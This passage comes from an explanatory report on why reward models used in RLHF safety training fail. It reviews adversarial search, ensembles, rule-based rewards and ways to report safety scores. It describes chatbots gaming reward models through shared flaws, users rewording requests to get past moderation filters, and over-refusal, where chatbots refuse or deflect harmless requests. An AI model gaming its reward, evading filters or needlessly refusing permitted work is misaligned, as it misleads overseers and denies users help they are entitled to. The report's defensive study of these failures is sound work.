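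The team applied the repair only to reward models with 8 billion parameters, not to the three larger ones in the table. Chatbots trained against the repaired models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. Other AI models, including the Llama 405B model that had missed so many failures, judged the chatbots, so this result is less reliable than the attack rates.

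In the tests with a gold model, the repair only slightly raised the best quality the chatbots reached. It mainly delays the decline. A developer who already stops training at the right moment would gain little from it, but finding that moment requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers using a reward model usually lack.

The whole process took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, because each round requires training an attacking chatbot and a new reward model.

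On the original RewardBench, safety accuracy went from 0.854 to 0.851, a difference of about two of the 740 safety prompts. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 0.833 to 0.840. A developer who compared the two reward models on this benchmark would have seen no reason to pay three times as much for the repaired one, and no warning of how soon the ordinary one would fail in training. The benchmark's replies come from ordinary chatbots, and the two reward models rank those about equally well but differ on replies that appear only after optimisation.

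### What carries over to harm scores

Adv-RM tests general answer quality. The failures it finds are replies that repeat the prompt, lack punctuation or contain gibberish. These replies are useless but mostly harmless, so a scorer that measured only harmlessness would be right to rate them as safe. The 100%, 83% and 79% rates therefore don't measure how often someone could get a dangerous reply past a safety scorer. Of the studies of the quality curve, Rafailov and colleagues' study of DPO is the most relevant to safety, because they report similar trends on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

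The argument about selection also applies to harm scores, because it depends only on the scorer making mistakes. Optimising against a cost model means driving its score down, and the search finds replies that are more harmful than their scores suggest. But with harm scores, unlike quality scores, the chatbot can easily get a good score without exploiting the scorer's mistakes, by refusing to answer.

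Which route the chatbot takes depends on what else the developer rewards. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the two scorers from Safe RLHF rate three possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Cost score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | −3 | no |
| Blunt, full answer | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Full answer in a caring tone, with warnings | 4 | −0.5 | yes |

A chatbot trained only to lower the cost will refuse harmful requests, but it may also learn to refuse harmless ones, or to deflect them as the chatbots trained against the Llama reward model did. The Llama chatbot in that experiment answered 2% of ordinary questions correctly, down from 35%, and a harmlessness score would barely have reflected this drop.

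A chatbot trained for helpfulness with a cost limit of 0 will move towards the third reply, because that reply meets the limit and is as helpful as the blunt answer. The second objective removes the incentive to refuse everything, but it also pushes the chatbot towards harmful replies that the cost model misses. Errors near the boundary are therefore more dangerous in training than their share of a test set suggests.

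Users can search for a moderation filter's mistakes even when no model is trained on its score. A user who rewords a request until an answer gets past the filter is doing a form of best-of-n sampling. If the filter misses 5% of harmful replies and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts will produce at least one miss 64% of the time.

Adv-RM's search would be straightforward to adapt to harm. It could look for replies to dangerous requests that a cost model scores below 0 but an unrelated guard model classifies as unsafe. Adapting the repair would be harder, because either model could be wrong and people would have to confirm that the replies are harmful.

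Adv-RM automatically labels an ordinary reply as better than the one its search found. This label may be wrong when the request is dangerous, because the ordinary reply may also be harmful, perhaps even more so. Using a canned refusal as the better reply would be safer, but training on a thousand pairs in which the refusal is always preferred would teach the scorer to favour refusals. The new data would therefore also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, with the helpful reply labelled as better.

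## Checks that make the score safer to rely on

REFORM and Adv-RM repair only the faults that a search finds in one reward model. To catch any faults that remain, a developer can also have additional reward models score the same reply, have a separate model apply written rules, and have people read a sample of the results.

### Asking several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. If the members make different mistakes, a reply that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the rest, so wide disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of turning the members' scores into one:

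- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

The table applies these rules to invented harmlessness scores from five members, with λ at 0.5. (With a cost model, the worst case would be the highest score, and the variance would be added.)

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
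|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Harmful, overrated by one member | 0.2, 0.0, 6.0, 0.1, −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.69 |
| Harmful, overrated by all five | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the second reply above the safe one because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The other two rules correct this, but none of the three catches the third reply.

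Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, working with small open models and measuring true quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same data but with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. In some tests they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

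When a chatbot chose the best of up to 12,500 replies, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when trained on the flipped labels. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in quality but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which noticeably lowered the chatbot's final quality.

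With flipped labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times when a chatbot was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. Training on the mean evidently led the chatbot towards replies that some members overrated. These results concern general answer quality as judged by another reward model, so they don't show that an ensemble catches harmful replies.

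### Why shared errors go unseen

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google were less optimistic. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each for every task. This let them compare ensembles whose reward models all started from the same language model with ensembles whose reward models each started from a different one.

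Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two that came from different language models disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the summaries each method chose with summaries from the untuned chatbot. Those chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of reward models from one language model and 90% for an ensemble from five language models.

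The rule for combining scores made little difference here. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, which doesn't fit well with the results of Coste and colleagues.

Minimums and medians also require the members to share a scale. Because each member can add its own constant to every score on a prompt, the lowest of five scores may simply come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

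η × (r(x, y1) + r(x, y2))²,

where η is a small positive weight. The penalty pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes members comparable with one another, but it doesn't create a safety boundary, because a pair of two harmful replies is also centred on zero. Reward models trained on labels for single replies don't need the correction.

Even the more varied ensembles had faults that all their members shared, and chatbots learned to exploit them. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data were lists, but after a chatbot was trained against an ensemble, roughly half of its replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Chatbots trained to write factually accurate summaries wrote shorter ones and avoided errors in numbers by leaving the numbers out.

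A little algebra shows why adding members doesn't help with such faults. Suppose each member's error is s + u, where s is the same for every member and u is independent from one member to the next. The mean of k members then has an error with variance

Var(s) + Var(u)/k,

while the disagreement between members reflects only Var(u). If both variances are 1, going from one member to five cuts the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and no number of members can bring it below 1. The part that remains causes no disagreement.

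Members trained on the same comparisons are likely to have a large s. If the harmful replies in those comparisons were mostly rude, every member may overrate a polite harmful reply. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but poorly on text far from the training data, where all the members can err in the same direction. Optimisation pushes a chatbot towards such text.

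Training several language models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and reported less over-optimisation than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other designs and cites a comparison in which members with small sets of extra weights throughout the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the last layer. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one, which reduces the compute needed for scoring but produces only one score, so disagreement between members can't be measured.

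### Ten scores from one network

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten identically configured reward models gave widely varying scores to the same reply. The paper describes the models as independently trained, but an appendix shows that they differ only in their final scoring layers. The team trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, including Anthropic's comparisons and data from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They then froze the network beneath its scoring layer, attached nine more scoring layers and trained only those ten layers.

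Even so, their scores differed a lot. On each of the four parts of RewardBench, including safety, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred reply was above 3.8. This is a standard deviation of almost 2 points, about the size of the gap between the refusal and the full answer in the serial-killer example. A reply near a moderator's threshold could pass or fail depending on which scoring layer the moderator used. Because 3.8 is a lower bound for all four parts, it doesn't show whether safety scores are more or less stable than the others.

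Some of the spread could come from the arbitrary constants, so Banerjee and colleagues also measured how much the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores varied across the ten models. It varied substantially, so the constants can't be the whole explanation. But this variation doesn't measure ranking errors, because the gap can vary widely without changing which reply scores higher.

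The team then used the disagreement in training, penalising a chatbot more heavily for drifting from its starting point on replies where the ten scores varied more. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, and measured quality with a larger reward model. Average quality was practically the same, at 0.34 and 0.31, but the share of copies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. Some of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty overall. In the paper's formulas, the ordinary penalty has a weight of 1, while the new one is weighted by the variance of the scores, which on RewardBench was usually well above 1.

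The most practical use of disagreement is to choose which replies a person should read. The Adv-RM experiments support this, but only when the disagreement is large.

### Comparisons with replies to other prompts

When every model in an ensemble has learned the same flaw, the training data have to change. Robust reward model (RRM) training, a method from 2024, adds comparisons between a reply written for the prompt and one written for a different prompt, and labels the first as better.

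Suppose the data contain a good reply about boiling eggs and a good reply about tax returns. RRM can add one pair that labels the egg reply as better for the egg question, and another that labels the tax reply as better for the tax question. A scorer that judged replies only by their length, tone or formatting would give each reply the same score both times, so it could not rank both pairs correctly. Its lowest possible average loss would be 0.69 per pair, which it would get by scoring the two replies equally. To do better, the network has to use the prompt.

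The new comparisons weaken the spurious correlation but don't remove it, because the original pairs stay in the data. In those pairs, tone or length may still predict which reply people preferred.

The automatic labels are also risky for a harmlessness scorer. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a reply about tax returns is useless but harmless, while the reply that belongs to the prompt may contain instructions. Labeling the second as better would train the scorer to favor harmful replies. A developer could add new pairs only where the original reply is known to be safe, but a refusal borrowed from another prompt might still suit the new one. These objections follow from how the method works, and a developer would need to test how much they matter in practice.

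### Written rules and a fixed grader

The people who compare replies can also have their own habits. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured replies to users in distress that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting a preference like this usually means collecting new comparisons. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI replaced the safety comparisons with written rules, which are easier to change.

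The rules sort requests by the kind of reply they should get. A request for advice on committing a crime calls for a short apology and a plain refusal. A user who mentions self-harm should get a more sympathetic refusal, and an ordinary request should get help. The method then works as follows:

1. Break the rules into short statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" or "provides a response to at least some part of the request".
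2. Ask a fixed language model, the grader, whether each statement is true, and record the probability it gives to "yes".
3. Combine these probabilities into the chances that the reply belongs to each of five classes, ranging from ideal to containing forbidden content.
4. Multiply each probability by a fitted weight and add up the results.
5. Add this sum to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and train the chatbot on the total.

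To fit the weights, the team had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts: an ideal one, flawed ones and an unacceptable one. The rules determine the order of the four. For each pair of replies, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total score of the worse reply − total score of the better reply),

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives forbidden instructions a 4 and a good refusal a 1. The loss is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. If the fitted weights add 2 points for refusing and subtract 3 for complying, the totals become 1 and 3, and the loss is zero. With only about 20 weights for each kind of request, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

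The weights compensate for the faults of a particular reward model, so a developer who changes the reward model has to fit them again. The total also includes that model's arbitrary constant for each prompt, which is why Mu and colleagues subtracted the score of the ideal reply to the same prompt when they plotted the totals. The grader's answers don't include this constant, because each concerns a single reply, so they suit a threshold better than the total does.

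The method depends on a capable grader. The team labelled 518 replies by hand and found that a grader about the size of GPT-4 judged 93.6% of the statements correctly. The next size down was correct on 74.8%, and the smallest on only 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 93.6% may be slightly too high, because the team had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same collection of replies.

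### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three large chatbots: one trained only for helpfulness, one also trained on people's safety comparisons, and one trained using the rules. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Safety training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
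| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 here combines the first two columns with the formula normally used for precision and recall. The rules clearly produced fewer needless refusals than the human comparisons, but their lead in F1 over helpfulness training alone is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The chatbot trained on human comparisons was the only one that produced no forbidden content in this test, so a developer who considers a dangerous answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer it.

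F1 hides that choice because it treats the two columns alike. A chatbot that never refused a harmless request but produced forbidden content 15.3% of the time would also score 91.7%.

The team also tested the chatbots on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and graded the replies in three ways. The table shows the share of replies rated safe by each method.

| Safety training | Grader that applied the rules in training | OpenAI's moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
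|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Human comparisons | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Written rules | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

All three graders ranked the chatbots in the same order, and the grader used in training did not noticeably inflate the score of the chatbot it had trained. That is reassuring, though the test can't rule out errors common to all three. The graders' scores for the helpfulness-only chatbot also differ by 16 points, so a figure such as "86% safe" means little unless the developer names the grader.

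Rules could also correct a reward model that already favoured refusals. When the team added rules to the reward model trained on human safety comparisons, a medium-sized chatbot refused 16% fewer harmless requests. Its performance on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same.

According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method in its safety work since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it for later models. The company also acknowledges that handing safety checks to an AI system can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases.

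The rules cover only what someone has thought to write down. OpenAI notes that some qualities, such as what makes an essay good, are hard to reduce to short statements, and harm can be just as hard to define when it depends on a subtle implication or builds up over several turns. The experiments also don't measure how far a chatbot can be trained against the grader before over-optimisation becomes serious.

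### Giving unreliable rules less weight

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to weight safety rules without fitting the weights to preference data. The researchers chose ten rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of discrimination, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of replies on each rule. They then trained a smaller reward model to predict the ten ratings.

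The weights depend on how spread out each rule's ratings are. The measure is entropy, which is zero if a rule gives every reply the same rating and highest if it uses all the ratings equally often. For a rule k with entropy H(k), the weight is

w(k) = e^(−H(k)/τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all rules), with τ = 2.

A rule that uses all five possible ratings equally often has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of replies one of the five ratings and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33. If these were the only rules, the first would have a weight of 0.34 and the second 0.66.

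Li and colleagues justify this by showing that, across the ten rules, those with higher entropy were worse at picking the reply that people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons and −0.96 on *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They suggest that widely spread ratings resemble guessing. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule is useful. A rule that gave every reply the same rating would have the lowest possible entropy, and so the greatest weight, but it couldn't tell any two replies apart. A developer needs to check that the pattern holds for a new set of rules before applying it to them.

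On the safety part of RewardBench, the method did moderately better than equal weights.

| Scorer, all built on Llama 3.1 8B | Safety overall | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 66.6% | 13.6% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% | 70.4% |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 88.5% | 72.4% |

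Most of the improvement came from using ten rules instead of a single score. ENCORE's weights added 3 percentage points overall, or about 22 of the 740 prompts, and only 2 points on the harmless prompts. But on a different base network, they raised accuracy on the harmless prompts from 42.0% to 68.8%. Li and colleagues tested only whether the scorer ranks pairs correctly, so it is unknown whether the advantage would last if a chatbot were trained to maximize the score.

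The paper wrongly places OpenAI's rule-based rewards among methods that weight all rules equally, because Mu and colleagues fitted their weights. Fitting requires ranked replies, which ENCORE doesn't need, but fitting can reveal that a rule is useless even when its ratings are tidy.

### Reporting a safety score

None of these methods makes a score trustworthy by itself, so how a developer reports the score also matters, and the four steps below would make it much more informative. Each step has some support, but no published experiment seems to have tested all four together.

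**The grader should have had no part in training.** The evidence for this is good. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their chatbots with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and also with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2's grades showed more reward hacking, with quality falling as the chatbots moved further from their starting point. A separate grader should therefore differ in its training data as well as its weights. The case for choosing one from another company or model family rests partly on reasoning rather than evidence, though Llama 405B's failure to notice many faults in a Llama-based reward model supports it. Using two unrelated graders and reporting both figures takes little extra work.

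**Evaluators should fit the threshold on human labels.** In their evaluation, Mu and colleagues chose the threshold for each statement using the replies they had labelled by hand. Thresholds carried over poorly between the two HelpSteer datasets, so the labelled replies should resemble the text being rated. Evaluators should report the threshold, the number of labelled replies, and the error rates on held-out prompts.

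**People can read a sample that includes high-scoring replies.** Reading only the flagged replies shows how many were false alarms but not how many harmful replies got through. Suppose a scorer flags 500 of 10,000 replies, and people confirm that 400 of the 500, or 80%, are harmful. They then read a random 300 of the 9,500 replies that passed and find 6 harmful ones, or 2%. That implies about 190 of the 9,500 are harmful, so the scorer caught roughly 400 of 590 harmful replies, or 68%.

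Finding no harmful replies in a sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If people read 300 randomly chosen replies and none is harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If they read only 100, that limit rises to about 3%.

Besides the random sample, reviewers should separately check the highest-scoring replies, because optimisation tends to concentrate a scorer's mistakes there. Human checks of Adv-RM's attacks support this for general quality, but the claim about harm still rests mainly on argument. Reviewers should not know which chatbot wrote a reply or what score it received. Mu and colleagues hid the chatbots' names and shuffled the replies, but their reviewers were members of the research team and so less independent than outsiders would have been.

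**Reporting refusals separately** is the check with the strongest evidence. The first chatbot that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety comparisons had a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The comparisons for harmless requests included too few refusals marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but this was enough to cause the problem. The team replaced one reply to each harmless request with a refusal, ranked the refusal low, and trained the model again.

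The ordinary Bradley-Terry model in the ENCORE tests had a similar fault. In three of the four groups of requests that called for a refusal, it preferred the refusal at least 92% of the time, but it also preferred the refusal for 86% of the harmless prompts. A single average of 66.6% doesn't show either result. A developer should therefore report at least the share of dangerous requests that received a harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused. The developer should also count blank and off-topic replies separately, because they are neither harmful nor useful to the person who asked.
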